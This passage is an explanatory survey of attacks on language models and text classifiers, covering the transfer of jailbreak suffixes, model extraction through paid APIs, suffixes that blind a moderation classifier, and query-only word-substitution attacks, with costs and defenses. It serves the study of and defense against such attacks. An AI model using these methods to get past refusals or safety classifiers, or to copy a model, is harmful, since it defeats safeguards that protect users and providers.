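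Transfer was inconsistent. Some triggers worked on the open models MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. The test also favored the attack, because Meade and colleagues tested the triggers on the same 25 requests they had used to build them. Even within the Llama 2 family, triggers built on the 7-billion-parameter version failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

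Meade and colleagues link the difference to how developers taught the models to refuse. They use *fine-tuning* to mean training on examples of good answers, including refusals. *Preference optimisation* instead trains the model on judgements about which answers are better. Six of the 13 models (two versions each of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling) were trained for safety with preference optimisation, and these were the hardest to attack. Even triggers built directly on Llama2-13B-Chat, with full access to its weights, raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

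One of their experiments shows that a proxy can reliably refuse ordinary unsafe requests and still be easy to attack with triggers. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7B, which had no chat training, on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. Across five sets of unsafe requests, the imitation gave harmful answers to 0.2% on average, compared with none for the original. But triggers built on the imitation itself quickly made it comply.

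The same experiment also bears on whether triggers transfer easily from a copy to its original. Meade and colleagues built triggers on 21 models or groups of models, including the imitation, and even the best of the other sources gave almost no transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat. The imitation had the target's architecture and had learned from its answers, a closer match than most attackers could hope for. The result covers only one target, though, which was hard to attack even directly.

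The training method doesn't fully explain which models resist the triggers. OpenChat-3.5, which had no preference optimisation for safety, also resisted them. GPT-3.5 did have preference training, yet Meade and colleagues confirmed that triggers transfer to it, though they found little transfer to GPT-4. They treat both GPT results cautiously because OpenAI may have changed the models or added filters since 2023.

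The preference-trained models may also be less robust than these results suggest. Zou and colleagues had built a suffix on Llama2-7B-Chat that worked on 84% of new requests. When Meade and colleagues repeated that experiment, their results closely matched the originals on Vicuna, but differed more on Llama2-7B-Chat and varied widely between triggers. They stopped each search after 24 hours, and some searches on preference-trained models had not found a working trigger by then. They tested only this attack method, and say that triggers that transfer to preference-trained models may exist.

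When a trigger worked on a fine-tuned model, it usually worked on new requests too. Triggers built on 25 requests also succeeded on requests about hate speech and controversial topics, which those 25 did not cover. So the attacker's main difficulty was finding a suitable proxy, and more requests would probably not have helped much.

### What predicts transfer

Ball and colleagues examined the models' internals to find out why some suffixes transfer and others don't. They used four small open models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. For each model, they built 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried the suffixes on requests other than the ones they were built for.

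They measured each suffix against the model's *refusal direction*. As a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The refusal direction *v* is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. A suffix *s* pushes the request *x* away from refusal by

$$\text{push} = \langle a_x, v\rangle - \langle a_{x+s}, v\rangle$$

where *a*ₓ is the activation for the request alone and *a*ₓ₊ₛ the activation with the suffix. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If *v* is (2, 0), the request's activation is (3, 1), and the suffix changes it to (1, 2), the push is 6 − 2 = 4. The second number also changed, from 1 to 2, but this is a sideways movement that doesn't affect the push.

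Suffixes with a larger push transferred to more requests in all four models. Sideways movement had a smaller effect, and this effect differed between models when Ball and colleagues analysed the factors together. The similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success, so an attacker gains little by choosing practice requests that resemble the ones they care about.

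The push, the sideways movement and the request's own position along the refusal direction together explained 69% of the variation for Qwen but only 19% for Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues also changed the search to favour suffixes with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best version succeeded on 855 of 40,000 combinations of request and suffix, up from 552. The success rate was still only about 2%, but the increase supports the view that the push helps to cause transfer.

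Most of this concerns transfer between requests on a single model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, worked fairly often on Qwen, but those built on Qwen rarely worked on Llama 3.2. Transfer can therefore depend heavily on which model is the proxy and which is the target, so a threat model can't rely on a single transfer rate for the pair.

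An outside attacker also can't easily use the push to choose suffixes, because calculating it requires a model's activations. The attacker can get these from the proxy but not from a closed target.

### Does secrecy of the weights help?

These experiments support the view that keeping a model's weights secret is nearly pointless, because an attacker can build the trigger on another model. They also support the opposite view, that secrecy gives real protection because transfer is too unreliable for an attacker to plan on.

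The first view is strongest for classifiers trained on public data. On SNLI entailment pairs, an attack built on a proxy works almost as well as one built on the target. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that a developer who builds on public embeddings also gives attackers access to part of the target. Na and colleagues' results on sensitive information show that a proxy can work even without the target's training data. For chat models, the main evidence is the 2023 result on GPT-3.5.

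For chat models, the evidence favors the second view. Nearly all the suffixes failed on Claude 2 in 2023, and Meade and colleagues found no average gain on several open models. Transfer often fails for classifiers too, as in the spam results and many of the Yelp figures.

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. As with the data-free words moved from ESIM to DA, an attacker with one try gets the average result, and one who can test many triggers on the target gets the best. Suppose that each trigger has a 10% chance of transferring, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* triggers works is then

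$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^k$$

If each trigger has an independent 10% chance of transferring to the target, the chance that at least one of twenty works is about 88%. An attacker can test all twenty with few queries and needs to see only the target's output labels. Unreliable transfer is therefore a serious obstacle for an attacker with no query access, but may matter little to one with a small query budget.

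This only helps if some triggers transfer. Meade and colleagues built 63 triggers, three on each of their 21 source models, and found that almost none worked on Llama2-7B-Chat except those built on that model. The triggers' chances of transferring may also be far from independent, because triggers built on the same proxy tend to share its peculiarities. In that case, twenty triggers from one proxy would help less than the calculation suggests, and an attacker would do better to use several different proxies.

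A developer can't know how well triggers will transfer to a new model, since this depends on which proxies attackers have. The developer can test transfer from the open models closest to its own, especially any that share its base model or training data. The result would be a lower limit on the risk, because an attacker may find a better proxy. Anyone who bases a threat model on such a test should state what each proxy had in common with the target and how many triggers the attacker could try.

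## A proxy trained on the API's own answers

An attacker with query access doesn't have to hope that some open model resembles the target. They can train a proxy model on the target's own answers, a technique known as model extraction. The full attack has five steps:

1. Collect inputs of the kind the target accepts. They don't need labels.
2. Send the inputs to the target and record its answers.
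3. Train a proxy to give the same answers.
4. Build the attack on the proxy, whose weights the attacker has.
5. Test the attack on the target.

In the third step, the attacker looks for the proxy *g* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i),\, g(x_i)\big)$$

where *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the inputs, *f* is the target, and *L* measures how far the proxy's answer is from the target's. The correct answers don't appear in this formula. The target's answers take the place of labelled data, and the proxy's weights take the place of the target's weights.

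*Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021), which uses extracted models to obtain private information, gives a typical threat model. The attacker sees only the target's outputs and sends few enough queries to avoid a ban. Their inputs may come from a different distribution than the target's training data, and their proxy may have a different architecture than the target.

### Copying a classifier with meaningless text

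Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, showed that an attacker needs to know little about the target's training data. They created the targets by fine-tuning BERT, a language model with public weights, on several tasks. The attacker fine-tuned the same public model on the target's answers, without any of the original training data.

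The queries were either Wikipedia sentences with the rare words replaced or strings of random words drawn from Wikipedia. For language inference, the target labels pairs of sentences, and it almost always labelled two unrelated sentences "neutral" or "contradiction", which gave the proxy little to learn from. Krishna and colleagues therefore made each hypothesis by copying the premise and replacing three of its words, which produced a mix of all three labels. With Wikipedia sentences as premises, this raised the proxy's accuracy from 52% to 76%. The attacker thus needs no examples, but does need some idea of how the two halves of an input relate.

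The table gives results for real Wikipedia text. MNLI is a language inference dataset with the same three labels as SNLI, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's accuracy | Proxy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
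| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

On MNLI, random words worked almost as well, giving a proxy with 76.3% accuracy, and so did label-only access, with 77.1%. The number of queries mattered more. Accuracy was 68.0% with a tenth as many Wikipedia queries (about 39,000) and 79.3% with ten times as many.

### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the proxy gives the correct answer. Agreement is the share on which it gives the target's answer, right or wrong. A company that wants to sell a copy of the target cares about accuracy, but an attacker cares more about agreement, because the attack works only if the target makes the same mistake as the proxy.

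On MNLI, the proxy repeats at least about 31% of the target's mistakes. The two models agree on 82.2% of pairs, but the proxy is right on only 77.8%, so they must make the same mistake on at least 4.4% of pairs. That is about 31% of the 14.2% that the target gets wrong.

BoolQ has only two possible answers, so the same figures give the exact share of the target's mistakes that the proxy repeated, which was 62% with 9,427 queries and 75% with 471,350. Any two models would share some of these mistakes, for example because a question is hard or both models favour "yes".

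Agreement on ordinary test questions may also be a poor guide to agreement on attacked ones, which look quite different. Krishna and colleagues found such a gap on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, where they measured agreement with F1, which compares the words in two answers. If the correct answer is "Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre" and the model answers "Bogusławski Theatre", every word in its answer is right (precision 1), but it has only two of the three correct words (recall 2/3). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.8, or 80 on the usual scale.

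The proxy's answers matched the target's with an F1 of 86.6 on real SQuAD questions, but only 59.2 on new nonsense questions like those in its training set. Models that Krishna and colleagues trained on the real data with different random seeds also matched each other better on real questions (90.4) than on nonsense ones (53.0).

### Attacking a reading-comprehension model through its copy

Nizar and Kobren (2020), in *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*, used the same kind of copy to attack the target, a smaller version of BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD.

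They made up their queries with Krishna and colleagues' method. They drew random words from a Wikipedia paragraph, put a question word in front and added a question mark. One question about a video game was "By 3D the became that released the cause total lexicon, the was Doom networks?", and the target answered "multiplayer features". In a second version, the paragraph was also made of random words.

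Nizar and Kobren sent 87,599 queries, the number of training questions in SQuAD. They don't report the cost, but Krishna and colleagues had estimated $115 for that many queries. On 1,000 real questions, the target scored an F1 of 89.9, the proxy trained on Wikipedia paragraphs scored 83.6, and the one trained on random words scored 75.8. Nizar and Kobren did not measure how often the proxies' answers matched the target's.

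The attack, an older method called AddAny, adds ten words to the end of a paragraph to make the model give a wrong answer. It starts with random words, then tries 20 candidates at each position in turn and keeps the one that worsens the model's performance most. The words are usually gibberish, so the correct answer stays the same. AddAny needs the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, which the attacker can get from the proxy when the target returns only text.

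AddAny normally stops when the model's top answer no longer shares a word with the correct one. At that point the proxy may still rank the correct answer second, and a slightly different model may rank it first. Nizar and Kobren therefore kept searching until none of the proxy's top several answers shared a word with the correct one.

They compared this with AddSent, which needs no proxy. AddSent turns the question into a statement with a false answer, such as a wrong name or date, and adds that statement to the paragraph.

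| Attack | F1 on the proxy | F1 on the target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.6 (Wikipedia), 75.8 (random words) | 89.9 |
| AddAny on the Wikipedia proxy, usual stopping rule | 9.7 | 68.3 |
| AddAny on the Wikipedia proxy, stricter rule | 10.9 | 42.4 |
| AddAny on the random-word proxy, usual stopping rule | 3.7 | 76.1 |
| AddAny on the random-word proxy, stricter rule | 3.6 | 52.2 |
| AddSent, one false statement | – | 56.5 |
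| AddSent, best of several false statements | – | 53.2 |
| AddAny on the target itself, using its probabilities | – | 5.9 |

With the usual stopping rule, the attack using the proxy did less damage than a false statement that required no extraction. With the stricter rule and the better proxy, it beat the best version of AddSent by 11 points. That version gets several attempts at the target for each question, so the single-attempt version is probably the fairer comparison, and the attack beat it by 14 points. But the attacker had already used 87,599 queries to train the proxy. Over 1,000 questions, this comes to about 88 queries each, though the attacker can reuse the proxy on any number of further questions.

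The random-word proxy was easier to fool, but attacks built on it transferred worse, so an attacker who chose between the proxies by how easily they were fooled would have picked the less useful one.

The experiment helped the attacker because the proxy and the target had the same architecture and started from the same public weights. The attacker also needs the correct answer to each question, because the search measures how far the model has moved away from it. Someone who writes the question or can read the paragraph can easily supply that answer, but the attack is still not entirely free of labels.

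Nizar and Kobren also don't compare their proxy with one trained on SQuAD itself, which anyone can download, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from querying the target and how much from having any reading-comprehension model to develop attacks on.

Extraction is easy in large part because the attacker can start from public pre-trained weights. Krishna and colleagues also tried QANet, a model they trained from scratch. It reached an F1 of 79.6 when trained on SQuAD's own data, but only 58.9 when trained on the target's answers to Wikipedia queries. A larger BERT model scored 90.6 and 86.1 in the same two settings. A threat model for this attack should therefore list a suitable pre-trained model among the attacker's resources, even though anyone can get one.

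Extraction also works less well if the target can decline to answer. In the second version of SQuAD, a third of the questions have no answer in the paragraph, and a target trained on it gave no answer to most of the nonsense questions. The best proxy that Nizar and Kobren could extract from that target had an F1 of 57.9. They kept the number of queries the same, and suggest that more queries would have helped. An attacker could also throw away the unanswered queries and keep querying.

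### What makes an attack on the copy transfer

*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) reports the comparison missing from the SQuAD experiment. Wallace, Stern and Song sent about 4.5 million sentences to each of the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran, which returned only text, and trained a proxy on each service's translations. The proxies came within 0.6 points of the services on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

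One attack changed a few words of the English so that a German word in the translation flipped to its opposite. This worked on 77% to 88% of sentences against the proxies, and 12% to 23% of those successes carried over to the real services. Multiplying the two rates for each service gives an overall success rate of about 19% for Google, 18% for Systran and 10% for Bing.

Wallace, Stern and Song also looked for universal triggers, averaging gradients over a batch of sentences as in the 2019 search. Adding one German word seven times made Systran's output almost unrelated to its original translation, with a BLEU score of 5.5 between the two. Adding seven random word pieces instead left the score at about 60. Another phrase made Bing leave out both the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 tests. These results are from April 2020, and the researchers reported them to the companies.

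Attacks built on a model trained on public human translations instead of Google's answers transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks built on the extracted proxy. Querying Google therefore roughly doubled the success rate, but an attacker who never queried it would still have had some success.

They also tested a defense on a target of their own. The defense generates several good translations and returns the one most likely to push a copy's training in the wrong direction. The table gives the BLEU score between the target's and the copy's outputs, which measures agreement, and the transfer rate of one type of attack.

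| Defense | Agreement (BLEU) | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 38% |
| Weak | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| Medium | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| Strong | 53.5 | 27% |

Transfer fell steadily as agreement fell. It probably can't fall to zero, because two models trained independently on separate halves of the data still had a transfer rate of 11.5%. The defense also made the target's translations slightly worse and required it to generate 100 alternatives for each sentence.

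Accuracy fell along with agreement in that experiment, so it can't fully separate the two. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) comes closer. They extracted six news classifiers with different architectures, always using a small BERT as the proxy, and then attacked the targets with typing errors in the words that mattered most to the proxy. The proxies were almost equally accurate, at 89.3% to 90.5%, but some were far more useful to an attacker than others. The share of altered texts that the target misclassified ranged from 27.7%, when the target was a large RoBERTa model, to 47.5%, when it was another small BERT.

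The same distinction applies to hiding the target's probabilities. Krishna et al. concluded that this doesn't work as a defense, because the proxy's accuracy barely drops. He et al. also found a small drop in accuracy, between 0.4 and 2.6 points on their four datasets, when the target returned only labels. But transfer fell by 8 to 15 points, for example from 47.5% to 33.0% on news topics. Label-only access therefore seems to protect more against adversarial inputs than against copying. The size of the effect is uncertain, because some settings that only rescaled the probabilities changed transfer by as much.

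He and colleagues also report that their attack was, in the best case, more than twice as effective as "black-box" alternatives. But they list results for the alternatives at two extraction budgets, so these attacks evidently ran on the extracted proxy too. If so, the comparison shows the benefit of using the proxy's gradients but doesn't show how the attacker would have done without a proxy.

### The price of the queries

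He and colleagues estimate that the queries for their four targets would cost between $7.10 (for 7,098 blog posts) and $520 (for 520,000 reviews) at Google's prices. IBM charged three times as much. For the blog posts, $7.10 is close to the minimum, because a proxy trained on a tenth as many queries was right at most 37% of the time, compared with 88% for the full number. Krishna and colleagues had to extrapolate most of their estimates from other services, because Google sold no API for language inference or reading comprehension.

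The estimates for translation are much further apart. Wallace, Stern and Song put the cost of their English-to-German data at "as little as $10". Krishna and colleagues give a price of $2,000 per million sentences of 100 characters, or about $9,000 for 4.5 million. The lower figure is presumably based on getting translations for much less than list price. Krishna and colleagues mention two ways to do this: opening many accounts with free allowances and collecting answers from a provider's public web page.

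These prices are from 2019 to 2021 and exclude the cost of training the proxy. Still, cost is unlikely to stop anyone from building a proxy for a classifier, so a provider has to rely on detecting or limiting the queries.

### Extracting chat models in 2026

A chat model has no fixed set of labels for the proxy to learn, and its answers can run to hundreds of words. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction methods and ten defenses under the same conditions. The attacker saw only the target's text output. In the main comparison, the target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the proxy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. Most methods drew their queries from a pool of mostly real user requests.

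Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on six standard tests and *fidelity*, the similarity in meaning between the proxy's answers and the target's, where 1 is a perfect match. They varied the query budget for four of the methods. SeqKD trains the proxy on the target's answers. SODA also teaches the proxy to prefer the target's answers to its own. Model Leeching keeps only the final answer from each response, and QEDKS generates follow-up questions as it goes.

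| Method | Accuracy with 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries | Fidelity with 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% / 61.1% / 60.5% | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.14 |
| SODA | 60.9% / 61.1% / 61.4% | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.16 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% / 61.1% / 56.3% | 0.34 / 0.07 / −0.01 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% / 59.1% / 57.7% | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.35 |

More queries hardly helped and sometimes did harm, which may mean that extraction changed the proxy little. The proxy could already follow instructions and answer test questions before it saw any of the target's answers. The results don't include its scores at that point, so they don't show that 100 queries are enough to copy a chat model. The BERT proxies had no training on the task at first, so their accuracy was a better measure of what they had learned from the target.

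Model Leeching is another example of how a proxy can be accurate without agreeing with its target. With 1,000 queries, it matched SeqKD's accuracy, but its fidelity was only 0.07 because it had never trained on the target's full answers. Such a proxy would probably be poorly suited to building an attack that depends on how the target words its replies. Liu, Zhao and colleagues did not test this, as their benchmark doesn't cover adversarial inputs.

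They tested the defenses on a pair of Qwen models with 1,000 queries. The defenses have different aims:

- Three try to recognise extraction from the queries. Two of these flagged every batch of QEDKS's generated questions, but at most one in twenty of SeqKD's batches, which look like normal use. The false-alarm rates are rough, because they come from only four batches of harmless queries.
- Three change the target's answers to make them less useful for training. One of them cut QEDKS's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8%, but had little effect on SeqKD or SODA.
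- Three hide a statistical mark in the answers and look for it later in a suspected copy. None did so reliably.
- One compares a suspected copy's answers with the target's. It tended to rate unrelated models as more likely copies than the real ones.

Even if they worked perfectly, the last two approaches would be of little use against an attacker who only wants a proxy, because someone who builds triggers on a proxy has no reason to show it to anyone. Krishna and colleagues had noted this limitation in an earlier marking scheme, which can identify a copy only if the thief makes it available.

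An attacker worried about marks in the API's answers can rewrite them before training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested this on the Llama pair with a paraphrasing model and with translation into French and back. Paraphrasing lowered the proxy's accuracy by at most 4 points but reduced fidelity by more than half, to between 0.14 and 0.17. Back-translation lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points and left fidelity below 0.1.

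The mark was weak even without rewriting. Only one scheme gave a stronger signal after training on marked answers, and its *p*-value (the probability of a signal at least this strong by chance) was 0.31, far too high to accuse anyone of copying. Paraphrasing raised it to 0.53 and back-translation to 0.80. Rewriting could still make sense for someone who plans to release a copy, but someone who wants a proxy for attacks would give up much of the resemblance to the target for almost no benefit.

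### Copying a chat model's abilities

Extraction can also serve to improve the extractor's own models, and the largest reported cases are of this kind. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude models' answers in this way. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic says the laboratories exchanged more than 16 million messages and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

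These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributes them to Anthropic, so it isn't independent confirmation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

If Anthropic's figures are right, the three laboratories collected about 180 times as many answers as Nizar and Kobren did, but averaged only about 670 per account. A limit on each account would have to be very low to stop such a campaign. At the same average, an attacker who wants 87,599 answers would need about 130 accounts.

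A laboratory that wants Claude's abilities can discard its wrong answers, add data from elsewhere and keep training, all of which may make the new model better and less like Claude. An attacker who wants a proxy needs to keep the mistakes, but may need to copy only one narrow task. The 16 million exchanges are therefore weak evidence of how well a trigger built on one of the resulting models would work on Claude.

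Such a model could still become a useful proxy by accident. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can build attacks on it without querying Claude during the search. Evidence that this would work is mixed: triggers built on imitations often transferred to GPT-3.5 but almost never to Llama2-7B-Chat.

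## Attacks that only query the target: scores, labels and query budgets

An attacker with query access can also search on the target itself instead of a proxy. They send it altered texts, watch how its answers change, and keep the alterations that help mislead it. The attack then doesn't have to transfer from another model, but each step of the search uses up queries.

### Random words on SNLI

Arockiaraj and colleagues found their random SNLI triggers, such as "zombie", with the simplest search of this kind. They drew words from the vocabulary and picked a trigger by the model's loss. They had the model's weights, but this search doesn't use them. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model returns, so an attacker with score access could run the same search through an API.

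The table compares the random search with two methods that do need the weights, the gradient search and "nearest neighbour". Nearest neighbour takes a small step along the gradient and picks the closest word. The last column gives words that Arockiaraj and colleagues guessed by hand. Each cell shows the accuracy with the trigger in place.

| True label → wanted label | No trigger | Random search | Gradient search | Nearest neighbour | Guessed |
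|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment → contradiction | 90.96% | sisters: 0.60% | mars: 0.12% | nobody: 0.06% | except: 5.14% |
| Entailment → neutral | 90.96% | zombie: 0.18% | joyously: 0.03% | no: 0.18% | spaghetti: 19.59% |
| Neutral → entailment | 88.07% | rats: 10.36% | mars: 1.42% | mars: 1.42% | because: 95.67% |
| Neutral → contradiction | 88.07% | no: 3.52% | cats: 2.63% | cat: 0.51% | except: 41.24% |
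| Contradiction → entailment | 79.53% | talents: 66.72% | amusing: 66.08% | touching: 66.69% | because: 69.62% |
| Contradiction → neutral | 79.53% | festival: 66.08% | joyously: 59.55% | anxiously: 66.02% | spaghetti: 89.75% |

The paper reports 0.003% for "joyously" on entailment pairs, but the table uses 0.03% because a single correct answer out of about 3,300 pairs is already that much.

On entailment pairs, the random search came within half a percentage point of the gradient search. The gap was largest for neutral pairs pushed towards entailment (9 points) and contradictions pushed towards neutral (6.5 points). Guessing words was unreliable, and two of the guesses made the model more accurate.

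Random search fell further behind on film reviews, where the triggers had three words. It cut accuracy to 11.3% on positive reviews and 20.3% on negative ones, compared with 8.6% and 9.3% for the gradient search. A longer trigger has more possible word combinations, so random draws cover a smaller share of them.

The experiment was small, with one SNLI model and one reported word per method and label pair. Arockiaraj and colleagues don't say how many words they drew, so we can't work out how many queries the search would have taken. They also don't say which examples they used to choose the words. The accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 3,329, 3,278 and 3,235, which add up to the 9,842 labelled pairs in SNLI's development set. They therefore measured the triggers on that whole set and may well have chosen them on it too. With over 3,000 pairs per class, choosing them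 on the same set would inflate the results only slightly.

A bigger limitation is that, as with MINIMAL, the figures don't measure how often the model gave the label the attacker wanted. For example, when the attack used "no" on entailment pairs, many of the errors were probably "contradiction" rather than "neutral".

### What a universal trigger costs in queries

An attacker who tries 1,000 words on 50 examples each needs 50,000 queries. The number of words they have to try depends on how common good triggers are. If a share *q* of the vocabulary works well enough, the number of random draws needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one such word is

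$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

If one word in a hundred works, the attacker needs about 300 draws, or 15,000 queries at 50 examples per word. If only one in a thousand works, they need about 3,000 draws, or 150,000 queries.

The attacker can use fewer queries by screening candidates first. Ten examples are usually enough to separate a strong trigger from a useless one, so they could try 1,000 words on ten examples each and then test the best 20 on 50 examples, for a total of 11,000 queries. Longer triggers don't necessarily take more queries when the target is easy. Song and colleagues found a highly effective three-word trigger for entailment pairs among just 256 random strings, and testing that many on 50 pairs each would take 12,800 queries.

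At the prices He and colleagues assumed for extraction, about $1 per 1,000 queries, the full 50,000 queries would cost around $50, roughly what it cost to train a proxy for a sentiment classifier.

This search can still work if the target hides its scores and returns only labels, because the attacker can rank words by how many of the 50 labels each one changes. A word like "zombie" would stand out. The count is less useful when every word has a small effect, as with contradictions, or when the attacker builds a longer trigger one word at a time and the first word lowers the probabilities without changing any labels.

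Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, carried out a universal attack of this kind on a commercial service, OpenAI's text-moderation-007. This classifier flagged hateful, explicit or otherwise harmful text and returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. It was free to use in February 2024. They searched for a suffix that would stop the classifier from flagging anything, using the sum of the scores as the loss and no proxy.

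Each suffix was built on 20 harmful texts and tested on 554 others. The classifier missed about 34% of the texts without a suffix and 99.2% with a suffix found in 2,000 requests. It missed 94.8% with a shorter suffix, which took 40,000 requests to find. Each request carried 32 texts, so the two searches scored about 64,000 and 1.28 million texts. A query budget should therefore specify whether it counts requests or inputs.

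### Rewriting one text at a time

Most query-only attacks on classifiers rewrite a single text instead of looking for a universal trigger. They usually replace words with near-synonyms, so that a reader would still give the text its original label.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which needs score access. It first finds out which words matter by deleting them one at a time. As long as the label stays the same, the importance of word *i* is

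$$I_i = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

where *y* is the correct label, *x* the text, and *x*∖ᵢ the text without that word. Say the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for the full text and 0.60 after the attacker deletes "uniforms". That word then has an importance of 0.35.

TextFooler starts with the most important word and considers up to 50 synonyms for it. It discards any that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. The attacker can check both without querying the target. If a remaining synonym changes the label, the attack is finished. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the synonym that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

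*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of queries by choosing better candidates. The attack ranks the words similarly, then uses a public copy of BERT on the attacker's own machine to suggest replacements that fit the context. Li, Ma and colleagues compared it with TextFooler and an earlier genetic algorithm on a BERT model trained on SNLI, which was 89.4% accurate before the attacks. All three attacks use the target's scores.

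| Attack | Accuracy after changing the hypothesis | Queries per pair | Accuracy after changing the premise | Queries per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 14.7% | 613 | – | – |
| TextFooler | 4.0% | 60 | 20.8% | 142 |
| BERT-Attack | 7.4% | 16 | 16.1% | 30 |

These counts are so low partly because SNLI hypotheses average only eight words. Ranking the words takes about eight queries, which leaves BERT-Attack roughly eight more to find a replacement. Longer texts require many more queries. On film reviews averaging 215 words, TextFooler needed 1,134 queries and BERT-Attack 454. On fake-news articles averaging 885 words, they needed 4,403 and 1,558.

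The model's design made little difference to how many queries TextFooler needed. It used 57 queries per sentence pair on InferSent, an older SNLI model, and 58 on ESIM, and reduced their accuracy to 3.5% and 5.1%. Querying the target model itself mattered more, since BERT still correctly labelled 59.3% of the altered texts that fooled ESIM.

Some of the "errors" may be correct answers, because altering the text can change the right label. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered SNLI pairs, the labels agreed 85% of the time. In one of their examples, "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running". If the premise mentions only a kid, the altered hypothesis no longer follows, and the right label becomes "neutral".

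A universal trigger takes fewer queries than per-input attacks only if the attacker wants to change many texts. A 50,000-query search for a trigger uses as many queries as running TextFooler on about 830 SNLI pairs or BERT-Attack on about 3,100. For a single text, the per-input attack needs far fewer queries, and the result looks more natural than a hypothesis that starts with the trigger word "zombie".

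### Why losing the scores raises the count

Jin and colleagues tested how much TextFooler depends on its word ranking by choosing the words to replace at random instead, while changing the same share of each text. BERT's accuracy on SNLI under attack was 59.2% with random selection, compared with 4.0% with the ranking. An attacker who sees only labels would lose more than this difference, because the random version still used scores to choose the synonyms.

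Suppose fooling a model requires changing two particular words of an eight-word hypothesis, and each word has 50 synonyms. If the model returns scores, the attacker can rank the eight words, try 50 synonyms for the first and keep the one that helps most, then do the same for the second. This takes about 108 queries. If the model returns only labels, the first change leaves the label the same, so the attacker can't tell which word or synonym to keep. They would have to try pairs of changes, and 28 pairs of positions with 2,500 synonym combinations each make 70,000 possibilities. Many different combinations usually work, so the real search is shorter, but the attacker still gets no guidance until the label changes.

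Label-only attacks avoid this problem by working backwards. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, start by replacing words with random synonyms until the label changes, up to 30% of the text. The attacker now has a successful but clumsy attack, and tries to make it resemble the original again:

$$\max_{x^*}\; S(x, x^*) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x^*) \neq f(x)$$

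Here *x** is the altered text and *S* measures how similar it is in meaning to the original *x*. The attacker can compute *S* on their own machine, so they can use it to guide this part of the search even though the target returns no scores. They need to query the target only to confirm that the label is still wrong.

Even so, the confirmations require many queries. Maheshwary and colleagues first put back as many original words as they can without losing the wrong label. For each replaced word that remains, they try the original once more and then, if necessary, each of up to 50 synonyms. With two replaced words in a hypothesis, this step could take up to about 100 queries, more than TextFooler's average for the whole attack, though many words have fewer than 50 suitable synonyms. A genetic algorithm then combines and changes the resulting texts for up to 100 rounds, and the attacker must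 check new candidates in each round.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce this number. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, 2024) argues that earlier label-only methods use too many queries to produce good results on a limited budget. It reports better results on datasets, including three for language inference, and on two real APIs. According to *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), HQA-Attack saves queries by using one synonym to predict a promising direction for each word, instead of testing every synonym.

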